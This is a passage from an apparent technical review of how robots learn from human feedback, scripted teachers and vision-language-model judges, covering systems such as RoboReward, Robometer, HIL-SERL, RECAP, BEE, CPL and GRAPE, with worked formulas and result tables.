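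These results conflict less than they seem to. SDP helps because the reward model rates flailing as bad from the start, as both people and scripts do. Forty-eight answers also cover only the early part of learning, where Metcalf and colleagues had found people at least as good as the script. Scripts seem fairly trustworthy for judging whether a method gets an agent started. There is much weaker evidence that they are reliable for judging the final stage of learning or the size of the gaps between methods.

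More recent results also vary by task. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that replacing scripted labels with human ones lowered its method's score from 108.1 to 90.8 on one walking dataset, but raised it from 105.7 to 109.3 on a hopping one. On door-opening and drawer-opening tasks, which four people from outside robotics labeled, scores changed by less than 2 points. Human labels probably match the programmed rewards more closely on these tasks because it is easy to see whether a drawer is open.

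### Style, skill and attention

Programmed rewards often ignore how a movement looks, but people notice it. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which five volunteers compared pairs of clips with the programmed scores shown on screen. In one kind of pair, most of them preferred the clip with the lower score because the other looked clumsy or indirect. The researchers displayed the scores to help with close calls, and in those cases the volunteers may have acted much like a scripted teacher.

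People also differ in skill. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024), 20 people new to the tasks taught simulated robots, once by rating single clips as good or bad and once by comparing pairs of clips. They made about 14 ratings a minute, but only about 9 comparisons. On two tasks with a programmed score, one of the researchers got better results than the participants' average, though from only one run per method and task. One participant, who may have misunderstood the task, gave ratings that left a simulated cheetah learning to run with a score below −10, while most other runs ended above 20.

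White and colleagues also reported separate averages for the three most successful participants, which show what the method can do with a good teacher. But a household robot would have to learn from its owner, who may not teach as well. The third task, a backflip, had no programmed score, so the researchers watched videos of the results and judged that both methods could teach it.

A person who knows the reward function well probably answers more like a scripted teacher than an ordinary user does. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025), one person taught a simulated drone to fly loops, giving 1,000 usable answers over 4 hours and 43 minutes, including training. The same person had designed the programmed reward for the scripted version of the experiment.

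Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues list fatigue, distraction and repeatedly clicking the same answer as attention problems familiar from survey research, but they knew of no study that had measured how fatigue or distraction affects feedback for reinforcement learning.

People's standards can also shift. The online workers in MacGlashan and colleagues' dog-training experiment rated the same behaviour differently depending on what the dog had done before. B-Pref's simulated teachers don't take earlier behaviour into account in this way. Their tie threshold moves with the agent's average return, but they otherwise judge pairs by the same rule throughout training.

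### Public datasets of human labels

Researchers can reuse other people's labels instead of scripting a teacher or recruiting annotators. This works best in offline reinforcement learning, because the clips do not change as the agent improves.

*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) released crowdsourced labels for 30 tasks, covering more than 15 million steps of behaviour and filtered twice to remove poor answers. Its labelling software lets people rate clips, compare them overall or on separate qualities such as speed and posture, draw boxes around important objects, or mark key moments. Policies trained on the human labels performed competitively with policies trained on well-designed programmed rewards.

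This resource puts real people back into the experiment but removes only half of the circularity. Yuan and colleagues drew their recordings from standard benchmarks for simulated robots, games and driving, where researchers can still grade the result with a programmed reward, which they cannot do for the cup robot.

The crowd labels have already revealed a weakness in methods for choosing questions that did not show up with scripted answers. With a script, B-Pref's four-legged robot learned more when the algorithm asked about pairs on which its reward models were uncertain. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) introduces a more refined way of choosing questions, which matched or beat its rivals on most of 12 tasks with scripted answers. On Yuan and colleagues' labels, none of the tested methods predicted people's answers well, and none did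 better by choosing its questions than by asking at random. The paper's explanation is that the labels mix the opinions of many people, while the methods assume a single teacher.

Researchers have responded partly by adding errors and disagreement to the scripts. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) tests its method with up to 20% wrong answers and cites about 25% as a realistic rate of disagreement between people, a figure from research on language models. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) simulates several users at once, each of whom gives different weights to three features of a trajectory, and then corrupts 16% or 28% of the answers. The users disagree only about how much weight to give these features, which the researchers chose in advance.

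## Vision-language models as judges of robot behaviour

A scripted teacher can judge only tasks for which somebody has already programmed a reward. A pretrained model can work from a description in words, so researchers can use it on tasks that have no programmed reward. Language models came first, and vision-language models, which also accept images, then let researchers show a model what a robot had done and ask how well it had gone. Such a model judge, which scores behaviour in place of a person, might even work for the cup task.

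### Eureka: GPT-4 writes the reward code

Popov and colleagues needed several attempts to program a reward for stacking two bricks. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to automate this kind of trial and error. GPT-4 receives a short description of the task and the simulator's source code, with any existing reward left out, and writes 16 candidate reward functions. The system trains a policy on each candidate that runs without errors and grades the policies with a fitness function, a programmed measure of success. GPT-4 then receives the best candidate and a log of how each of its terms changed during training, which can reveal, for example, a penalty that had no effect. It writes 16 revisions, and the cycle repeats. Eureka runs five rounds from each of five fresh starts, so it tries 400 candidates per task.

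On 29 simulated tasks, its rewards beat expert-written ones 83% of the time, although the experts were the researchers who had designed the tasks.

But Eureka needs the fitness function to pick the best of 400 candidates. For 20 of the tasks, that function checks whether a pair of robot hands succeeded. Eureka turns a known test of success into a reward an agent can learn from, but it doesn't supply the test, and the cup task has none. Ma and colleagues also tried a variant in which people comment on the behaviour in plain language and GPT-4 revises the reward. This variant is closer to RLHF, and it needs human feedback again.

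### RL-VLM-F: a model compares two pictures

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) kept the usual process of preference learning but replaced the person who compares clips with a vision-language model, such as GPT-4V or Gemini. The method needed neither source code nor a fitness function to produce a reward. Bai and colleagues had proposed something similar for chatbots in 2022, mixing preference labels from a language model with labels from people.

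While the robot practises, the system stores camera images. It draws two at random and asks the model to describe each one and discuss which is closer to the goal, such as folding a cloth diagonally. A second prompt includes this discussion and asks which image is closer, if either. The system discards pairs for which the model reports no difference and trains a reward model on the rest with the Bradley–Terry formula. Each "clip" is a single image, so the formula's sum over steps has only one term. The policy then learns from the reward model as in PEBBLE. For a new task, researchers change only the sentence that describes the goal.

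On seven simulated tasks, including folding cloth, straightening a rope and passing a glass of water, asking the model to compare images worked much better than asking it to score each one from 0 to 1. But researchers have not settled which format is best. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) argues that absolute ratings make better use of the model than comparisons, and tests them in simulation and on a real robot.

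A single image cannot show how fast or how smoothly a robot moves. *MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore gave a language model numerical records of a simulated four-legged robot's movement. The model compared pairs of runs separately on speed, stability and smoothness, and a network learned a score for each quality. The reward was the change in the weighted total of these scores from one step to the next, the same rule DeepMind had used in the Playhouse. On four kinds of terrain, robots trained this way did as well as or better than robots trained on an expert reward with ten terms.

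People still designed part of the reward. Chen and colleagues described good behaviour to the model in English, saying for example that smaller deviations from the commanded speed are better, and left most of the numbers to the model. They set the weights by hand, and raised the smoothness weight from 0.1 to 0.25 on stairs and obstacles.

### RoboReward: one judge for many robots

RL-VLM-F trains a new reward model for every task. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a general one that takes a recording and the instruction and gives a score from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means no relevant change, 3 means good progress with a major requirement missed, and 5 means the final state meets every requirement. They built versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters on Qwen3-VL, an open-weight vision-language model.

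Their main difficulty was a shortage of failures. Public robot datasets consist mostly of demonstrations, and a judge trained only on successes can learn to give every video a 5. They turned successes into failures by either changing the instruction or cutting the video short. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a partial success if the instruction is to put the pepper on the shelf, and a complete failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. GPT-5 mini planned the new instructions, a smaller model wrote them, and GPT-5 mini checked the resulting scores.

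People directly scored about 16% of the training examples (7,337 of 45,072). These came from RoboArena, a project in which people test robot policies and score their progress. The others were demonstrations, which automatically received a 5, or altered versions that the models labelled.

The test set has 2,831 examples with instructions that do not appear in training. One annotator checked each example and removed it if the score seemed wrong. The 8-billion-parameter model's scores were off by 0.665 points on average, the lowest error among 22 models. GPT-5 mini came second with 0.691, ahead of the larger GPT-5 with 0.811.

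This ranking may favour GPT-5 mini, which had helped to produce many of the labels. Annotators saw its explanation before they accepted or rejected a score. The overall figure also gives each of the 23 data sources equal weight, so the 1,000 RoboArena recordings, which people had scored from scratch, hardly affect it. Training cut the 8-billion-parameter model's error from 0.847 to 0.768 on those recordings and from 0.894 to 0.660 on the others, a drop about three times as large. The model seems to have learned the labelling system better than it learned human judgement. The general models in the ranking date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

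Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues also trained a real robot arm on two tasks, comparing the models with a person as judges. The person recorded only success or failure at the end of each attempt, while the models gave scores from 1 to 5. Neither task was in RoboReward's training data.

| Source of the reward | Toy monkey moved onto a towel | Drawer opened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
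| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so the gap between RoboReward and the person is two attempts on the drawer task and five on the monkey task. Training with rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model designed for robotics, produced a much weaker policy, although the model's average error on the benchmark was 0.906, only about a quarter of a point per recording more than RoboReward's.

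### Robometer: learning from failed attempts

Laboratories produce plenty of failed robot attempts, but these are hard to score. In a successful demonstration, researchers can assume that progress rises evenly from 0 to 1, so the frame halfway through gets 0.5. But in a failed attempt, the robot may advance, slip back and advance again. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) only compares failed attempts with better ones instead of scoring them.

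Their training set contains about 1.06 million recordings of 21 kinds of robot and of people doing household tasks. The system builds its comparisons automatically:

- A successful attempt is better than a failed attempt at the same task.
- A recording that matches the instruction is better than a recording of some other task.
- A demonstration is better than an edited copy in which part of the video runs backwards.

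The model, built on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, takes two videos together as input and learns to predict which is better, along with progress and success at each frame. A version that scored each video separately and linked the scores with the Bradley–Terry formula ranked attempts much less accurately.

Very little of this signal consists of human ratings. RoboArena supplied between 1% and 2% of the recordings. The researchers also watched ten recordings from each data source to find where the task typically ended, which took about two minutes per source. People contributed far more by steering robots to record the demonstrations.

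To test the model, the researchers collected 976 new recordings at three institutions (a table in the paper lists 571). They measured how well it ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{correct pairs} - \text{wrong pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Robometer scored 0.64 (the paper also gives 0.66), and the better RoboReward model scored 0.50. If there were no ties, these scores would mean that Robometer ordered about 82% of pairs correctly and RoboReward about 75%. A version of Robometer trained without comparisons scored 0.31. A 500-million-parameter network trained on the same data, but without the pretrained vision-language model, scored 0.01, which is no better than chance. The difference between that score and Robometer's is probably the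 clearest measure of what robotics gained from language-model research.

Liang and colleagues also tested RL-VLM-F's approach, using GPT-5 mini to compare the final frames of two attempts. It picked the better attempt 55.5% of the time, compared with 82.5% for Robometer. Choosing at random would be right 50% of the time, but GPT-5 mini could also answer that there was no difference, which presumably counted as a miss.

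Robometer also outperformed RoboReward when used for training. A pretrained robot policy initially succeeded in 20% of its attempts to move a bowl from a dish rack to the table. After about 40 minutes of practice with rewards from Robometer, it succeeded in 85%, compared with 55% with rewards from RoboReward. On a two-stage task, putting toy corn in a pot and then putting on the lid, Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward produced no improvement.

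### Wrong scores, missed setbacks and contradictions

Model judges make mistakes that a person would easily catch. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the drawer stayed shut, and 2 out of 5 to one in which the robot opened it. When Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues prompted it to describe the failed attempt, it identified the objects correctly but reported that the gripper had closed around the handle and dragged the box. It also gave full marks to an attempt in which a toy monkey was still hovering above the towel.

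Such errors do more damage in training than on a benchmark, because training makes overrated behaviour more common. In the bowl experiment, RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot had picked up the wrong object. The system then ended the attempt as a success and reinforced the mistake. OpenAI's robot hand had similarly learned behaviour that its human raters overrated. Robometer also cannot detect contact forces, so it cannot distinguish a weak grip from a firm one until the object falls.

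Progress labels that rise with time are also wrong when a robot suffers a setback partway through a task. If it drops a bottle, picks it up again and finishes the job, the label keeps rising during the drop. Reversed video is a poor substitute for footage of real errors, because a clip of a robot lifting a bottle, played backwards, shows the robot lowering it gently rather than dropping it.

In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) released a benchmark of 3,156 recordings, about 16 hours, of a robot either handling parcels or scanning and storing medicine bottles. Annotations mark each stage of the task and the exact frames of each error. Their progress model keeps a memory of earlier frames, which helps when two stages look alike. It tracked progress more accurately than SARM, an earlier model trained on stage labels and reversed video.

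Even with the errors marked, someone has to decide how much progress an error costs. If progress was rising by α per frame and had reached *v*, an error lasting *L* frames lowers the label by

$$\min(\alpha L,\; v)$$

If progress has reached 0.4 and was rising by 0.002 per frame, a 30-frame error lowers it to 0.34. The reduction depends on how long the error lasts, so a dropped bottle lowers progress as much as an equally long failed grasp, even if the drop undoes more work. The benchmark has 400 marked errors in the bottle task but only 18 in the parcel task, and every recording ends in success.

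A judge can also contradict itself. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *TrustRoboReward*, had GPT-5 mini both score robot recordings and compare them in pairs. In 20% of pairs, the recording that won the comparison had the lower score. The comparisons agreed better with human experts, so the researchers treated them as correct and changed the scores as little as possible to fit:

$$\min_{\hat s} \sum_i (\hat s_i - s_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat s_1 \le \hat s_2 \le \dots \le \hat s_m$$

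Suppose the comparisons rank four recordings from worst to best, and their original scores, in that order, are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The middle two scores are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average, 2.5, rounded up to 3. The corrected scores are 1, 3, 3 and 5.

The correction removed every contradiction from the training data. On new examples, the resulting model's scores agreed with its comparisons 72% of the time, compared with 57% for the smaller RoboReward model and 68% for GPT-5 mini. But consistent scores can still be wrong. GPT-5 mini supplied both the scores and the comparisons, and where it compared two recordings wrongly, the correction made the scores wrong too.

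### Done, or done as this person wanted?

All these tests measure whether the robot completed its task. The owner of the cup robot may also care whether it carried the cup over a laptop, which way the handle points and whether there is a coaster underneath. RoboReward's scoring rules cover only the final state, so carrying the cup over the laptop would not lower the score. Robometer processes the whole recording, but its estimates depend on how the instruction is worded. When Liang and colleagues gave it a brief request to make coffee, its progress estimates stalled or fell during a successful attempt. A detailed description of the steps fixed this, but people rarely give such detailed instructions.

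*LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulated benchmark that grades task completion and preference separately. It pairs tasks such as "put the mug on the table" with three types of preference. A motion preference might be to avoid part of the table, and a skill preference might be to turn the handle outward. The third type comes from a user profile, which might mention that the person likes to protect surfaces, so the robot should choose a coaster. The benchmark has 37 preferences and 312 tasks, including, for comparison, some tasks with no preference.

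Current robot policies struggled to follow these preferences when given them in words without further training. Training on demonstrations helped, but the policies still had difficulty applying a preference in new settings, combining two preferences or handling a conflict between them. A program generated the demonstrations, and nobody trained a robot to follow their own preferences. Fifteen people reviewed the design and rated the preferences' plausibility at 8.35 out of 10 on average.

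The benchmark also leaves out any preference that the researchers could not put into words and measure automatically. Distance from a forbidden area is easy to compute, and a vision-language model can check the handle. The benchmark does not cover an owner who finds a movement unnerving without knowing why, or a robot that has to infer a habit from months of living with someone. Human feedback would be hardest to replace in these cases.

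*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* starts from people's ratings but assumes that each person will give only a few. Training a separate policy for each person would then be unreliable. Getting all those policies approved would also be hard, because devices such as powered leg exoskeletons for medical use need software validation and clinical evaluation in the United States. The paper's method, PREC, therefore sorts users into a small number of groups and trains one policy per group.

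Each group has a reward model that predicts whether its members would call a clip good or bad. The system measures how well a user fits a group by multiplying the probabilities that the group's model gives to the user's answers. If one group's model gives three answers probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, the product is about 0.50. If another gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, the product is 0.12, so the user joins the first group if both groups are equally common. The system then retrains the reward models on the new groups and sorts the users again. Users also count slightly towards the other groups, so that a small group's model isn't trained on only a handful of labels.

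When ratings were few and noisy, PREC served simulated users better overall than a single shared policy or a separate policy for each user. But real people's tastes may not fall into groups as neat as these programmed ones, and a household robot's owner may not resemble anyone in the data.

### How much human work do the judges save?

The case for replacing human judges is strongest where the outcome is visible and there is far too much behaviour for anyone to review. Robometer can score every frame of every attempt and search old recordings. In one experiment, it selected useful segments from a collection of unlabelled robot behaviour. Paying people to watch the whole collection for each new task would be hard to justify. On two tasks, policies trained on the segments Robometer selected succeeded on average 4.5 times as often as those trained on the best alternative selection.

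Using vision-language models as judges saved less human effort in the robot training experiments than it seems, because training one robot on a short task required little human feedback. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues trained each policy for 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per attempt. Each policy therefore made at least 86 attempts, and perhaps not many more, so a person may have had to judge success or failure only about a hundred times. Those human judgements also produced better policies than RoboReward's. In the Robometer experiments, a person still had to put the objects back after each attempt and could easily have pressed a button to record whether it had succeeded.

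Model judges therefore seem able to replace people who check large numbers of simple, visible results. The concern that they hide the absence of human feedback applies much more to personal preferences. A high score from a judge trained on task completion can look like approval when nobody has asked the person the robot is supposed to serve. A fair test would train one robot on its owner's judgements and another on a model's, then let the owner choose between them without knowing which was which. RoboReward's comparison with a person comes closest to this test, but that person only recorded whether the monkey was on the towel and the drawer was open.

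## Training robots from corrections and preferences

A person watching a robot can judge whether it succeeded, and can also take the controls when a movement goes wrong, which gives the robot an example of a better one. Several recent systems train robots on these interventions, and the newest start from a policy that can already attempt the task.

### Vision-language-action models

The nearest equivalent of GPT-3 for robots is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a pretrained network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that nearly all leading VLAs build on a pretrained vision-language model, so they start with some knowledge of what a cup looks like and what "near" means. An early example, RT-2, added movement tokens to the model's outputs, so it chose a movement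 much as a chatbot chooses its next word. Many later models instead produce continuous movements by refining random numbers into a smooth sequence.

Vision-language-action (VLA) models learn to move mostly by behavioural cloning, which means copying demonstrations by human operators. A small error can take the robot into a situation that no demonstration covered, where it makes a bigger error. The robot also copies the operators' hesitations.

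### How an intervention becomes training data

HIL-SERL, a system that Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, does not use a VLA model. It trains a new policy for every task, with only its image recognition pretrained. Training goes as follows:

1. An operator steers the robot to collect about 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished task, which takes around five minutes. A classifier learns to tell them apart.
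2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration buffer.
3. The robot practises while the operator watches. If it gets stuck or is heading for trouble, the operator takes over with a 3D mouse, then lets go.
4. Every step goes into a general buffer. The steps that the operator steered also go into the demonstration buffer.
5. Each training batch takes half its examples from each buffer.

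If the operator steers steps 61 to 80 of a 100-step attempt, all 100 steps go into the general buffer, and the operator's 20 also go into the demonstration buffer. The operator's steps therefore appear in training far more often than their share of the robot's experience would suggest.

The policy does not simply copy them. A second network learns *Q*, the expected return after an action, by moving its estimate towards

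$$r(s,a) + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

where *s′* is the next state and *a′* is the action the policy would take there. The reward is 1 when the classifier detects success and otherwise 0, apart from a small penalty for using the gripper in some tasks. The policy then shifts towards actions with a higher *Q*. Failed movements are informative too, and the policy can drop a human movement if it finds a better one. It also learns to hurry. With the discount factor of 0.97 that the researchers used for inserting a memory card, success 30 steps later is worth only 40% as much.

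Luo and colleagues trained 12 policies, for tasks such as plugging in a USB cable, assembling parts of an IKEA shelf and fitting a timing belt onto pulleys. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours per task, except for the belt, which took 6. Every policy succeeded in all 100 test trials. Policies trained to copy a comparable amount of human data had an average success rate of 49.7% and took 9.6 seconds per attempt, compared with 5.4 seconds for Luo and colleagues' policies.

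The corrections mattered most on the precise tasks. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, the robot inserted the memory card in 48% of trials and never assembled a car dashboard. But it flipped an object in a pan every time, and that movement is too quick for anyone to correct usefully. Luo and colleagues also warn against repeated long interventions that end in success, because these inflate the estimates of *Q*. This probably happens because training counts the operator's success towards the value of the robot's own behaviour.

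### π∗0.6 and RECAP

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, brought corrections to a large VLA model. They work at Physical Intelligence, a robotics company that had pretrained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Their method, RECAP, runs the robot on a task, sometimes with an operator ready to take over. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. A value network then learns to predict how many steps remain until success, and RECAP uses its predictions to estimate each action's advantage:

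$$A_t = \sum_{i=t}^{t+49} r_i + V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t)$$

The robot receives a reward of −1 for each step before the end, and a large penalty at the end of a failed attempt. Suppose the network predicts 400 more steps, so *V* is −400, and 50 steps later it predicts 330. The advantage is −50 − 330 + 400, or +20, because the robot is 20 steps closer to finishing than the network first predicted. If the second prediction had been 380, the advantage would have been −30.

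RECAP labels roughly the best 40% of the robot's own actions "Advantage: positive" and the rest "Advantage: negative". The VLA model trains on all of these actions with the label as part of its input, and it always receives the positive label when the robot is in use. The researchers chose this method partly because PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, needs the probability of each action, which is hard to compute for a model that refines random numbers into movements. A PPO variant trained on the same data folded far fewer T-shirts and shorts per hour than RECAP.

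Corrections count as positive regardless of what the value network predicts. This assumes that the operator always acts correctly, although Amin and colleagues acknowledge that even experts intervene inconsistently and cannot improve subtle qualities such as overall speed.

The robot learned to fold laundry, make espresso with a commercial machine and assemble packaging boxes in a factory. Training on its own attempts and the corrections more than doubled the number of successes per hour for espresso and varied laundry, compared with the same model trained only on demonstrations of the task. It also roughly halved the failure rate. The robot succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except varied laundry, which the researchers measured on button-up shirts. It once made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

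For T-shirts and shorts, the researchers used no corrections. After two rounds of 300 attempts each, the robot completed about 50% more items per hour, so success labels alone were enough to improve an already competent policy. Correcting the robot had also become difficult as it approached the operators' speed.

People could also use the success labels to express a simple preference. In one test, a folded T-shirt counted as a success only if its collar was centred and facing up, and the robot eventually achieved this 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues attribute the result to reinforcement learning without interventions, although their appendix lists 658 episodes with corrections for this test.

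### BEE: corrections as limits

Operators may be precise about one part of a movement and careless about another. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, use this to decide how closely a robot should follow them. BEE leaves the VLA model unchanged and trains a small network to adjust its proposed movements. Another network, the Correction Model, predicts how an operator would change each proposal and how much such changes vary. The penalty for departing from the predicted correction is

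$$\rho = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{(a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

where *D* is the number of values that describe the movement, *a_i* is one of the policy's values, *â_i* is the predicted correction and *σ_i* is its predicted spread. When operators helped a robot plug in a phone charger, the spread of their corrections differed about threefold between joints. The same departure would therefore cost roughly nine times as much on the most consistent joint as on the least consistent one. BEE looks for the actions most likely to succeed while trying to keep ρ below a fixed limit.

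Zhao and colleagues compared BEE with RLT and DSRL, two other methods that leave the VLA model unchanged. RLT also learns from corrections, but DSRL cannot use them and instead searches for better random inputs to the model.

| Task | VLA model alone | RLT | DSRL | BEE | Steps steered by a person (BEE) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plug in a phone charger | 90.0% | 58.3% | 93.3% | 100% | 12.2% |
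| Hang up a snack packet | 0% | 21.7% | 13.3% | 85.0% | 17.0% |
| Align a cloth with a frame | 36.7% | 73.3% | 31.7% | 90.0% | 65.3% |
| Place a bowl (simulated) | 28.3% | 76.7% | 30.0% | 90.0% | 27.4% |
| Average | 38.8% | 57.5% | 42.1% | 91.2% | 30.5% |

The charger and cloth results cover only the final, precise part of each task. BEE's lead is partly due to faster learning, since RLT reached 96.7% on the charger with about three times as much practice. The researchers wrote their own version of RLT because no public code existed.

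For every task except the cloth task, the operator pressed a button to signal success when the task was complete. The cloth task had a programmed reward based on how much the outlines of the cloth and the target overlapped in the camera image.

HIL-SERL scored 0% on the snack and bowl tasks, and the operator was in control more than 90% of the time. This is consistent with its earlier results, where attempts lasted at most 10 to 20 seconds and the memory-card policy practised for at least 320 attempts. Here, each attempt took up to a minute, and the robot had only 90 attempts on the snack task and 45 on the bowl task. A pretrained starting policy seems to matter most when the task is long and practice is limited, much as it did for text.

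### What a correction tells the robot

Suppose the cup robot is about to carry a full cup over a laptop, and its owner takes control and steers the cup around the laptop. The simplest way to use this correction is to treat it as a demonstration and train the robot to copy the movement in similar situations. HG-DAgger, the usual method of this kind, collects corrections and retrains the policy to imitate them. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) mentions a later method, RaC, which uses human corrections to learn how to recover during long tasks. But a robot that copies corrections also copies the operator's mistakes. On the phone charger task, a policy trained with the related method DAgger succeeded 63.3% of the time, down from 90% before any corrections.

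HIL-SERL, RECAP and BEE instead take the goal from a success signal and use corrections to help the robot reach it. This suits the phone charger, since few people care how the plug gets into the socket. It suits the laptop less well, because the cup reaches the table whether or not the robot goes around the laptop. HIL-SERL and RECAP both favour quick success, and the detour is slower, so HIL-SERL might unlearn it. RECAP would probably keep the detour because it always counts corrections as good. BEE would keep it if the robot's owner consistently steered around the laptop, but neither BEE nor RECAP would learn that the laptop was the reason for the detour.

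The moment of the takeover is informative too, since it suggests that the owner disliked what the robot was doing just before. Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIERECOVER*, use both the takeover and the correction to infer a reason that the robot can apply elsewhere. The operator also describes the problem in words, such as "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". A vision-language model turns this evidence into a small program that computes a cost:

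$$C = C_{\text{gate}}\,\big(C_{\text{correction}} + \lambda\, C_{\text{task}}\big)$$

The gate is 1 when the correction applies and 0 otherwise. For the laptop, it might be 1 while the robot holds an open cup, and the correction cost might rise as the cup approaches the laptop. The task cost, weighted by λ, keeps the robot from avoiding the laptop by never delivering the cup. The system checks each proposed program against all recorded corrections of the same type. When the robot acts, the VLA model suggests several movements and the system picks the one with the lowest predicted cost.

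With five to eight corrections per task, average progress on real tasks rose from 35.1% to 61.0%. The programs also worked with new objects and in new scenes, where a copied movement might fail. But a single takeover can have many explanations. The owner may have objected to the speed rather than the laptop, and the written description helps only if the owner can say what bothered them.

### Why DPO's cancellation fails for robots

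Preferences between recordings can also train a robot directly, without a reward model. DPO does this for text, but its derivation relies on two responses sharing a prompt, so that the normalising term β log *Z(x)* cancels. For a robot, the value *V\** of each state takes the place of that term. It is the return the best policy can expect from there, after the penalty for drifting from the reference policy. Without chance or discounting, the reward over a clip of *k* steps is

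$$\sum_{t=1}^{k} r(s_t,a_t) = \beta\sum_{t=1}^{k}\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} + V^*(s_1) - V^*(s_{k+1})$$

If two clips start in the same state, *V\*(s₁)* cancels, but *V\*(s_{k+1})* does not because the robot's actions lead to different final states. A clip that ends with the cup in the gripper has higher expected future reward than one that ends with the cup on the floor, and DPO's loss has no term for this difference. *V\*(s_{k+1})* disappears if both clips run to the end of the task, because no reward remains. Chance adds a further error whenever an action turns out better or worse than expected.

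*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem by changing the assumption about how people choose between two clips. The usual Bradley–Terry model compares the clips' returns, while this one compares their regret, which measures how much worse the actions were than those of the best policy. Suppose a robot is rewarded only for reaching a cup. In one clip its hand moves towards the cup, in the other it moves away, and it reaches the cup in neither. Both returns are 0, so the usual model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either clip. The regret model predicts that they will tend to prefer the clip where the hand moves towards the cup, because its regret is lower.

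Regret is the sum of the best policy's advantages with the sign reversed. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied, an action's advantage under the best policy is α log π\*(a | s), where α sets the strength of that reward. The values of the states are already inside this expression, so nothing has to cancel. Replacing the best policy with the one in training gives the loss for Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL):

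$$\text{loss}_{\text{CPL}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\alpha\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t^+\mid s_t^+) - \alpha\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t^-\mid s_t^-)\right)$$

The plus signs mark the preferred clip. Suppose each clip has two steps, and α and γ are both 1. If the policy gives the actions in the preferred clip probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and those in the other clip 0.2 and 0.5, the products are 0.25 and 0.10. The model predicts the observed choice with probability 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.10), or about 71%, and the loss is 0.34.

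Hejna and colleagues proved that CPL finds the best policy given unlimited comparisons from someone who chooses by regret. With limited data, many policies fit the comparisons equally well, including some that favour actions nobody has judged, so the researchers first trained the policy by behavioural cloning. On MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks with programmed rewards, CPL matched earlier methods that used reinforcement learning, ran 1.6 times faster and needed a quarter of the parameters. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on the same model of regret.

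### GRAPE: preferences without people

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, kept DPO's loss but applied it to whole trajectories of a VLA model that start from the same state. This fits the case in which the end values disappear, apart from the effects of chance. Their preferences came from a score:

$$R = \lambda_1 \log \pi(\zeta) + \lambda_2 \prod_i e^{-C_i} + \lambda_3\, I_{\text{success}}$$

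Here ζ is the trajectory, π(ζ) is the probability the policy gives it, and *I* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A vision-language model splits the task into stages, and a language model writes the cost *C_i* for each stage, for example to penalise collisions. Costs of 0.1 and 0.5 in a two-stage task make the middle product 0.55. GRAPE pairs the highest-scoring trajectories with the lowest-scoring ones, trains on these pairs, and repeats with new attempts.

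A VLA model trained with GRAPE succeeded 50.3% of the time on average in 300 real-robot trials covering 30 tasks. The same model reached 39.3% with DPO applied to single steps and 32.3% with imitation alone. When the researchers made safety the objective, collisions fell by 37%. People chose only the objective, and software ranked the trajectories, although Amin and colleagues later described GRAPE as learning from human preferences. The results show that preference training can improve a VLA model, but they don't show that people's comparisons would work as well.

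### What the training costs

The three intervention systems report human effort in different units, which makes them hard to compare.

| System | Reported effort | Source of the success signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HIL-SERL | 1 to 2.5 hours of training per task, 6 for the timing belt | Classifier trained on about 1,200 labelled examples |
| RECAP | 287 episodes with corrections for varied laundry, 429 for espresso, 720 for boxes | A person's label for each attempt |
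| BEE | 90 episodes per real task | Operator's button, or programmed overlap for the cloth |

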